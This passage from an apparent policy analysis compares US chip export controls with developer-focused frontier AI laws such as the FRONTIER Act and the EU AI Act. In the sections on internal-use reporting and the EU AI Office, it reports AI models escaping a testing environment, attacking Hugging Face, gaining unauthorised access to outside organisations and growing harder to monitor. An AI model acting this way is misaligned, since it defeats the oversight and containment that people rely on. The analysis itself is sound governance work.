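For several months, Chinese companies had American permission to buy the chips but received few of them. None had shipped as of May, and on July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. The delay was partly due to Beijing, which did not allow the purchases until around the middle of the year. Deliveries then picked up. Business Today puts Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China at $2.4 billion in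 the three months to October, although Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, attributes the same sum to "less-advanced chips". Nvidia has since stopped the shipments.

### Megaspeed and the blacklist

BIS could evidently count how many chips it approved for each buyer. Its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, suggest that it had much more trouble keeping count of them after delivery. Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. American authorities suspected that Megaspeed was also diverting chips to China, which the company denies.

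The investigation began in 2024. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list a month later. Lau and colleagues relay a New York Times account that Commerce agents pursued the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took over in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. By late November 2026, prosecutors had not charged anyone at Megaspeed.

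BIS did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which names companies that American exporters need a licence to supply, until November 23, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already complained publicly about the delay.

The blacklist had been frozen for every company, including Megaspeed. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that BIS had added no company since October 2025, and that the government had held off listing the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. A rule that automatically extended the blacklist to companies at least half-owned by listed ones lasted about six weeks before BIS suspended it until November 10, 2026, after trade negotiations with China (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). This is the clearest case of trade policy overriding a security rule, because officials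 had adopted the rule to close a known loophole and then suspended it without claiming that the loophole was gone.

Enforcement is weak partly because money is short. At the July hearing, Kessler described his enforcement unit as overburdened and defended a request for $215 million more, according to Legis1, a news site that covers Congress. In January, Congress was preparing to give BIS $235 million, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026), so the request would nearly double that amount. But a larger budget would not have changed the H200 decision or saved the ownership rule.

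A single regime would probably not have done better on trade. The President made the H200 decision himself, and the December 2026 proposals for a model regulator would place it in the Commerce Department, under the same Secretary as chip controls. Trade negotiators could then have offered to relax model testing as well as chip controls. Separate regimes at least limit how much a government can give away in one deal. They also leave other departments free to object, as the Treasury did, though BIS acted only after more than a year and a scandal.

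### Renting chips abroad

The largest gap in the chip regime was that a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could apparently rent time on them legally in another country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips during this time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre will supply a "significant" volume of computing to a company with a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The interim rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS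 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals roughly 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

At that size, a site would need nearly thirteen years at full capacity to perform the 3 × 10^26 operations in the test case. Any company that trains a frontier model in a reasonable time will therefore be far over the threshold. Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work across buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that share workloads. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a middleman who rents the chips to train or supply a model for a Chinese company. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

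The rule relies heavily on private companies checking one another. A chip supplier has to ask a foreign data centre who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of use, unless the recipient has an American parent and the supplier files monthly reports. BIS also threatens import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. A model-testing office could hardly make that threat, which is a good reason to leave chips with a trade department.

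The Export Control Reform Act may not support all of this, because Congress wrote it for goods, software and technology that cross borders, and renting out computing power is a service. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pushed for a Remote Access Security Act to supply the missing authority, and that Congress never passed it. BIS nevertheless maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since an October 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past arrangements significant but contestable. A court may side with the companies, which had relied on BIS's earlier advice that such rentals were legal.

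This is a general weakness of separate regimes. When a law is built around one object and the industry shifts to something the law doesn't cover, the agency must either wait for Congress or stretch its powers. BIS spent three years mostly waiting. The Romney bill's customer checks would have covered cloud providers from the start, but only to record who the customers were.

### The chip bills in the defence package

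Congress has responded mainly by trying to reduce BIS's discretion. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast introduced in the House, passed his committee 42 to 2 in January 2026 despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). According to Axios, the bill would require the administration to notify Congress before chips went to China and would let Congress block the sale.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April by the Republican Jim Banks with Elizabeth Warren and other senators of both parties, has a longer list of conditions. BIS would have to send two committees each application and proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. It would also have to certify that the buyer did not and would not support the Chinese military, and hand over the analysis behind that judgment. Every existing licence for covered chips would end immediately, and BIS would have to refuse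 new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department had given Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. BIS could relax the technical limits only if a committee of several agencies approved the change by majority vote.

Lau and colleagues describe a later draft of the bill that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. This would turn much of the interim rule's policy into law and resolve some of the doubt about BIS's powers.

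The Chip Security Act is meant to make chips easier to trace after delivery. In Warren's summary, any exported chip should carry a tag that shows officials where it is. This would give BIS the location data it lacked with Megaspeed, although location alone can't identify who is using a chip over the internet. Nvidia has already announced that some foreign cloud providers will have to verify the location of its chips.

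According to Eastland, the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed on December 3, 2026 to put both bills into the annual defence package, together with the MATCH Act on chip-making equipment. Congress had not yet passed the package. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's package.

The chip bills have made some of this progress because they are separate. They deal with one subject, which members of both parties already understand, and no one has to settle how to test a model before voting on them. The drafters of a joint regime would have to win agreement on chips and model testing at the same time.

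### Who sees the whole picture

The main objection to separate regimes is that no agency would see all the evidence about a company. Suppose a company steadily rents more chips, releases a model that does well on hacking tests, and is linked a few months later to a series of network break-ins. BIS would hold the rental records, the evaluators would hold the test results, and the Justice Department would hold the case files on the break-ins. Each set of records might look unremarkable on its own, and no official would have a reason to ask for the other two.

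Supporters reply that agencies can share information without merging. The agencies can sign an agreement, but a statute is stronger because it can override the confidentiality rules that limit what they may share under an agreement. For instance, Congress could order BIS to tell the evaluators within a week whenever a company applied to rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

Export law already contains a duty of this kind towards Congress. In December 2025 the Democrats Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren invoked it to demand information on the planned H200 sales (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, 2025). Mast used his own powers under the same act to publish the licensing records eleven months later, in the middle of a scandal, so a legal right to information doesn't guarantee a prompt answer.

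The Megaspeed case complicates the objection. Commerce, Justice and the Treasury all knew about the company, and Bessent said his department had wanted it blacklisted for months. More sharing would have made little difference, because the officials with the power to act already had the information. The same is true of Tencent, whose place on the Pentagon's list was public when BIS approved its chips.

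### The test case under separate authorities

The test case gives the objection more force. Under the American arrangements of December 2026, the first question is where the rented chips are.

| Event | Who learns of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training on chips in the United States | The cloud provider | Before training, but it need not tell BIS |
| Training in Malaysia, Chinese parent | BIS, through a licence application | Before the rental starts |
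| Training in Malaysia, Norwegian parent | The cloud provider; BIS may know only that the chips are there | Before training |
| Release | Government testers, if the developer volunteers | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access |
| Cyber safeguards fail | The developer, its victims, then the Justice Department | After release, perhaps after a crime |
| Somebody copies the weights | The developer, then any agency it tells | After the theft |

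The remote-access rule does not apply if the chips are in Ohio, because they have not been exported. This is true even for a developer with a Chinese parent, which is surprising because the rule is meant to keep American computing power from Chinese companies. If the chips are in Malaysia, a Chinese parent brings the developer within the rule, and BIS could refuse the licence before training began. But BIS would be judging the customer, without any test results.

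When an AI model's safeguards fail, prosecutors can charge the people who exploit the failure, and downstream defenders can repair whatever the attackers are using. Neither group has a standing power to make the developer fix the model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to use export controls to get a similar result from Anthropic.

There is another gap in how the authorities cover the theft. The November rule removed the January 2025 export control on model weights, which BIS had never enforced (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Prosecutors could still charge the thief under ordinary criminal law if they found him. Chip controls might hinder a thief with a Chinese parent company who wanted to offer the model to millions of users. But running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original, so a smaller operation could easily stay below the threshold.

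A law on sharing information would help in only some of these situations. If the parent company were Chinese and the data centre Malaysian, BIS could alert the evaluators months before release. If the chips were in Ohio or the parent company were Norwegian, no government body would have a record of the training run to share.

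## The case for joining developers' duties and leaving chip controls apart

The developer-centred design groups duties by who must carry them out. Before a release, a developer must judge how dangerous its new model is, how strong the safeguards should be and how closely to guard the weights, and each judgement affects the others. A worrying test result may call for both tighter limits on access and better security. The same few executives make these choices from the same test results. A supervisor who saw only the tests, or only the security arrangements, could hardly tell whether the developer had chosen sensibly.

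Chip controls mostly affect companies other than AI developers. The parties to an export licence are usually a chip maker, a distributor and a data-centre operator, most of which will never train a frontier model. Supporters would therefore leave chip and cloud controls with BIS, which already has the investigators and the licensing system.

Under this design, unlike under a single regime, the developer's supervisor could not learn about a training run from records of computing power or threaten to cut off a developer's chips. How much this matters depends on what else the supervisor can find out and order.

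### Supervising the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the fullest argument for making the company the object of regulation. Dean Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject rules on use as the main approach because a user can do little about a model that learned to deceive people during training. Such rules can also be very burdensome. Under a Texas bill of 2025, an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

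Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticize rules aimed at individual models, because developers keep finding new ways to make models more capable and a legal definition soon goes out of date. They would instead have the law cover the large companies that build frontier systems, and they estimate that there are five to ten of these in the United States.

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety often isn't a property of a model, but they focus on the company that runs the systems around the model rather than on the downstream email filters and bank controls that stop an attack. Suppose the company has one model that is a highly capable autonomous agent but has no secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such information. Each might pass a test on its own, yet the two together could be dangerous. Testing models also wouldn't reveal that a company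 had failed to vet a new employee who then sabotaged its security systems, or that it had let a rival state steal a valuable training method.

The paper compares frontier developers with banks. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it starts mismanaging its affairs, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI model on a developer's servers is more like the financial product, because the developer keeps changing the model and the safeguards around it. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer's later conduct has little effect on copies of weights it has already published.

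Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, that the law should cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Officials can track spending more easily than the technical properties of models, and a high threshold exempts small companies. A spending threshold also gives developers no reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, whereas a law that applied once they found one would.

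A spending test will miss a small company that cheaply reproduces what a large one has built. Supporters can reply that the large company usually gets there first, so its reports would give some warning. That reply is reasonable for dangers society can prepare for, such as a new kind of phishing, but poor for a model that can help make a weapon, because the warning would not stop the small company from releasing its version.

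The paper deliberately leaves open what duties the covered companies should have. It also says much more about why a developer's duties belong together than about who should control chips. To justify keeping chip controls separate, supporters have to rely on the simpler point that chip sellers are different companies from developers and do different things.

### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, comes close to this design. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes that draft's duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The July bill replaced this single threshold with three tiers, each of which includes the duties of the tiers below it.

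| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and incident reports | None |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A published safety framework, registration, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | A yearly audit of whether the developer follows its framework |
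| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Written answers to a verifier's findings | A licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months on whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

The first condition still applies to each model separately, so a company that spent billions on many smaller models, each below 10^26 operations, would fall outside the bill. Yet Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that many small models working together may be as dangerous as one large one. The supervisor would also have no independent record of computing use to check a developer's claim that it had stayed below the threshold.

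The bill joins the developer's duties in a safety framework, a document explaining how the company manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe which levels of ability the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, how it reduces the risk, how it secures unpublished weights and how it responds to incidents. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for all of this, so one official would set standards for both testing and weight security. The Romney bill had divided those two areas between its new office and CISA.

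The bill requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and breaking a promise in one can cost up to $1 million a day. This gives developers some incentive to promise little, and the minimum requirements are the main protection against that.

The auditor of a large developer checks whether the company kept its promises. The verifier of a very large developer also judges whether the promises were good enough, by assessing whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A large developer with a weak framework could therefore pass every audit, as long as the framework met the federal minimum.

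After each report from its verifier, a very large developer would have 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. But the system would start slowly. Even if the Under Secretary met the 180-day deadline for writing the rules and licensed a verifier the next day, a very large developer would have another year to hire one.

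Developers in all three tiers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The term covers theft of the weights, loss of control, actual catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If somebody's life is in danger, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

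Large developers must also report on models they use only inside the company, normally every three months. The July escape from OpenAI's testing environment is a good reason for this rule, because the danger arose without a release. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to the escape by seeking further provisions on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

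The bill covers misuse prevention less fully. Developers must explain in their framework how they reduce the risk that somebody will use a model for a catastrophic attack, but the bill doesn't separately require them to check who their users are. Ordinary fraud and harassment fall below the bill's threshold for catastrophe, so prosecutors and the states still handle them.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could stop or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including training and internal use as well as release. An order can be narrow, such as one that bars a single group of customers or allows the model to run only with certain safeguards. Orders also extend to modified versions of the model and, unless they provide otherwise, to later models trained largely on its outputs.

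The first step is a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too imminent. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has the first ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40.

The Secretary would then have five days to replace the provisional order with a final one, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so a department that missed the deadline would lose its power over the model until the facts changed. If it met the deadline, it could renew the final order every 90 days for as long as it could make a new finding of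 danger each time.

No court could review a provisional order before the final order was issued, except on constitutional claims. A developer that knew it was about to be suspended by mistake would have to rely on the Secretary's own hearing for up to six weeks. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

The most unusual clause makes these orders the only federal means of restricting a frontier developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It expressly binds the President. Any other federal action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The background is presumably June 2026, when the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit another. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of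 both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the Anthropic order and that a legal technology company sued over it.

The clause probably would not have prevented that order. The Commerce Department based the order partly on diversion to foreign military-intelligence users, which need not involve an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A government could avoid the clause by giving the same kind of reason again. The clause restricts officials most when they say openly that a model is about to cause a catastrophe, which is when most people would want them to have every available power.

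The clause also affects chip controls, because it covers any federal action that has the "purpose or effect" of limiting a developer's work on a model. If BIS refused a chip licence because the customer was training a model that threatened an imminent catastrophe, the developer could argue that the clause prohibited the refusal. BIS could still refuse a licence on the ground that the chips might reach the Chinese military. So besides leaving chips to another authority, the bill might stop that authority from using them as leverage over a developer in the most dangerous cases.

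### The office that would run it

Critics of the July text object that it barely creates the office meant to carry it out. The Under Secretary appears in a single line of the definitions, which lets the Secretary of Commerce fill the post without Senate consent. The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special hiring powers. Large developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

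The office's duties are heavy by comparison. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The office would also have to review every incident report from developers. The June draft gave similar work to the director of CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical experts more than the civil service scale allows. The July bill does not mention CAISI, so the government would start again with a new office, and its existing model testers would have no part in the scheme.

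Congress can easily fix some of this later by adding money and a proper founding section. The distribution of power is more deliberate. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but can ignore the advice. The Secretary also oversees BIS, so separate offices would administer the developer's duties and the chip controls, but one political appointee would still oversee both.

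The bill partly guards against neglect by the Commerce Department. State attorneys general can ask to receive incident reports and verifiers' findings, and can sue developers that break the reporting or verification rules. But state officials could not issue an emergency order.

### The test case under the July bill

Suppose the bill has been in force for a couple of years when the foreign-owned developer begins training its model. With $200 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years, it falls in the large tier and then has 90 days to register. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations could finish within that time, so the Under Secretary might not hear of the company until it had finished training.

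Registration would reveal who owns the developer, because a private company must name everyone with a stake of at least 5 percent. Commerce would therefore know whether the parent was Chinese or Norwegian, but the bill would treat both the same. It also would not require the developer to say where it rents its chips.

The parent's size could matter more than its nationality. The bill adds a developer's revenue and spending to those of its affiliates, so a subsidiary of a large technology company could count as very large. However, the definition of an affiliate, read literally, covers only companies linked through an intermediary, so a parent that owned the developer directly might claim that its own revenue and spending did not count. Sponsors can fix this easily, but until they do, whether the developer needs a licensed verifier could depend on its ownership structure.

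If the developer stays in the large tier, it avoids ongoing verification, so nobody licensed by the government judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It must still follow its own framework, including any outside testing the framework provides for, and publish the results of its risk assessments by the day of release. The government has no waiting period in which to examine the model. To block the release, the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, probably based on the developer's own reports.

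The bill gives the government few ways to respond when the cyber safeguards prove weak. A weakness that users have found but that has not yet led to a catastrophe is not in itself a critical safety incident, so the developer might not have to report it. If the developer had promised in its framework to fix such problems, the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce that promise. Otherwise the government would have to wait until the danger was great enough for an emergency order.

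If a very large developer's verifier concluded that its earlier approval no longer held, the verifier would have to report this within seven days. The company would then have to explain what it intended to do. Even here, the bill's penalties apply more clearly to failing to answer than to failing to carry out the repair, though the Under Secretary's rules could make some repairs compulsory.

The bill deals better with the theft. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours, and the Under Secretary could ask whether the company had protected the weights as it had promised in its framework. An emergency order would do little about the stolen copy, because it binds only the developer and people who knowingly act with the developer, which excludes the thief.

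Chip controls would then be the remaining tool, and BIS would need to know about the theft. The bill requires the Under Secretary to restrict incident reports to staff with a "specific need to know". A BIS official could well qualify, but the bill does not require anyone to pass the report on. Adding a sentence that requires the Under Secretary to alert BIS within a day of a reported theft would remove much of this problem without merging anything.

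### Trahan's revisions and the rival drafts

On November 19, 2026, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that addresses some of these complaints. The revised bill would create an Office of AI Security and let the government issue corrective orders. The outline did not include the bill's full text, so the exact conditions for these orders are not yet public. If the office could issue one before a danger became imminent, it could make the test-case developer repair its safeguards, which the July bill does not clearly allow.

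Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. This last change fits well with supervising the company, because a test of the finished model would not show how much of the work the developer had handed to an earlier model.

The revisions also change the treatment of state law. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the block on state laws made it harmful on balance. The July bill narrowed the block to risk disclosure, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting, but dropped the time limit. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA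 Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that Trahan's version would set a floor, so more protective state laws would survive.

This would protect the public if the federal office proved weak. It would also complicate the design, because a developer could answer to one supervisor in Washington and to stricter ones in several states. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that at a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued for a consistent national standard, while Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Butler's approach might satisfy both men if Congress set the federal standard high enough, since states would then have less reason to add to it.

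The SAFE AI Act takes a more intrusive approach and would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer released an outline of it in November with Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. Its plan is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison with banks than the FRONTIER Act is, because American bank examiners also work inside the largest banks. An evaluator working inside a company could notice a rushed test or a poorly guarded server long before either appeared in a report. A government would need many skilled people to do this well, and examiners who spend years in one company may come to share its views.

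Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other federal body could do so. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who wrote the critique of the June draft, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval would be a useful check on a vindictive Secretary but would slow the government in an emergency. The law would regulate Anthropic, whose June shutdown gives it an obvious interest in limiting who can order another.

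The company's draft builds on a framework it published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that this framework would cover only developers of very large models that have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The test-case developer earns too little and has spent an average of about $670 million a year, so it would not be covered unless it spent more than $1 billion in a single year. The same is true under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule. The July bill covers this developer because it counts three years of spending together.

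This difference shows how much the numbers matter, even among people who agree on the design. A regime that covers only the largest companies can be strict without burdening many firms, but a mid-sized developer with a dangerous model may then face no special duties. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier is a sensible compromise. Its main fault is that the company's size, rather than anything learned about the model, determines whether an outsider judges the safeguards.

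### How committees divide the subject

Congress's committee structure favours the developer-centred design. The draft Great American AI Act ranged from model safety to teacher training grants, and up to eight House committees could have claimed it. After the draft was split, the research and technology bills went to the Science Committee, which approved them in the summer. Saxena counts eleven of these bills, while Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports ten in a single session. The FRONTIER Act went separately to Energy and Commerce, which handles consumer protection.

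Other committees oversee chip exports, chiefly Foreign Affairs in the House and Banking in the Senate. The drafters of a joint regime would need the support of those committees' chairs as well as the commerce chairs. The FRONTIER Act reflects this division. It would require the Secretary to send Congress each emergency order within three days, but only to the commerce and judiciary committees. The bill would not require notice to the committees that oversee chip controls when a model had become an imminent danger.

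This doesn't prove that the design is better, but it means its supporters have fewer people to persuade. A divided regime could therefore become law mainly because Congress is divided. The timetable makes that more likely, because Congress can attach chip controls to the annual defence bill, which it passes almost every year, while the FRONTIER Act has no similar bill it could be attached to. Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the act in September, and Obernolte later hoped for a hearing in November. By December 1, Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

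A special committee on AI could bring the subjects together, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, have discussed creating one. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January 2027, declined in October to rule out a select panel in the House. Incoming committee leaders have since resisted the idea, making a panel less likely. In the Senate, Lau and colleagues report that Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI but lost the Democratic leadership election on December 1 to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

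Even if the House created such a panel, it might only be able to hold hearings. Select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor unless the House gives them that power, which would require the existing committees to give up some of their jurisdiction. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. By then, the chip measures in the defence package may already be law.

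## How joint duties on developers work in the EU and three US states

The European Union has applied a version of the developer-centred design since August 2025, and California has done so since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All four regulate the companies that build frontier models and leave chip exports to other authorities. The laws are too new to show whether they prevent disasters, but the summer's incidents have tested how much governments learn through them.

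### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build on them. The European Commission's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* classifies a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language. Developers of such models, whom the Act calls providers, must document the training process, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

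Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. These duties apply regardless of the company's revenue.

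Article 55 of the Act then requires the provider to evaluate and red-team the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. One article thus covers testing, safeguards and weight security. The Act's systemic risks also go beyond the weapons and cyber risks in the Romney bill's mandatory tests. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

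The EU's AI Act largely leaves people who misuse a model to national criminal law. Chip exports fall under the EU's dual-use regulation, a separate law on goods with both civilian and military uses, and national authorities issue the licences. The AI Act covers computing power mainly through a figure that each provider calculates for its own model, and no one requires the cloud company that rented out the chips to confirm it.

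### One framework per developer

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission released on July 10, 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in another way that it meets its Article 55 duties. OpenAI signed, while Meta refused and complained that the Code went far beyond the Act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

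Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework for the whole company. In it, the company defines levels of risk in advance and specifies what will trigger a new assessment and which safeguards it will use at each level. These safeguards can include filtering users' prompts and the model's answers, or giving access only to vetted customers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the full framework, but the public may see only a summary.

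For each model, the company must then identify the risks, measure them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle", so testing continues after release. The company records its reasoning in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the day the model enters the European market. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release.

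The same framework covers weight protection. The company must state which kinds of thief it is guarding against, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. The Romney bill lacked this link between test results and security. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that the Code addresses physical security and disloyal insiders as well as hackers.

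A signatory must have independent evaluators check some of this for each model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is generous because the signatory runs the search itself.

The Code and California's law overlap enough for one safety framework to meet both. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models, published a template that draws its required contents from each. A company could therefore use the same framework for several governments, although each government would still have to check whether the company followed it.

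### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The duties took effect in August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers the Commission has held since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's availability.

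A regulation in force since August 10, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out how the Commission would evaluate a model. The Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model. It can ask for at least as much access as the provider's own staff have, and can make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. Otherwise, the company could watch the tests and might adjust its model to pass them.

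The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if the matter is urgent and there is preliminary evidence of a breach. These measures can keep a model off the market. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

The AI Office needs staff to use these powers. Before enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them. This is a respectable team for reading frameworks, but evaluating several frontier models at once would stretch it.

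The AI Office began by sending companies requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The earlier date must be closer, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on August 26. According to Mondaq, developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and their monitoring after release, and more than 30 companies received a separate set of questions about copyright and training data.

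Mondaq calls the requests legally binding. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For AI products, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but for general-purpose models the Act lets the Commission require the information, and a company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

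The AI Office then looked more closely at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July. Anthropic's models had also gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. On November 6 it sent them more questions. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, these covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

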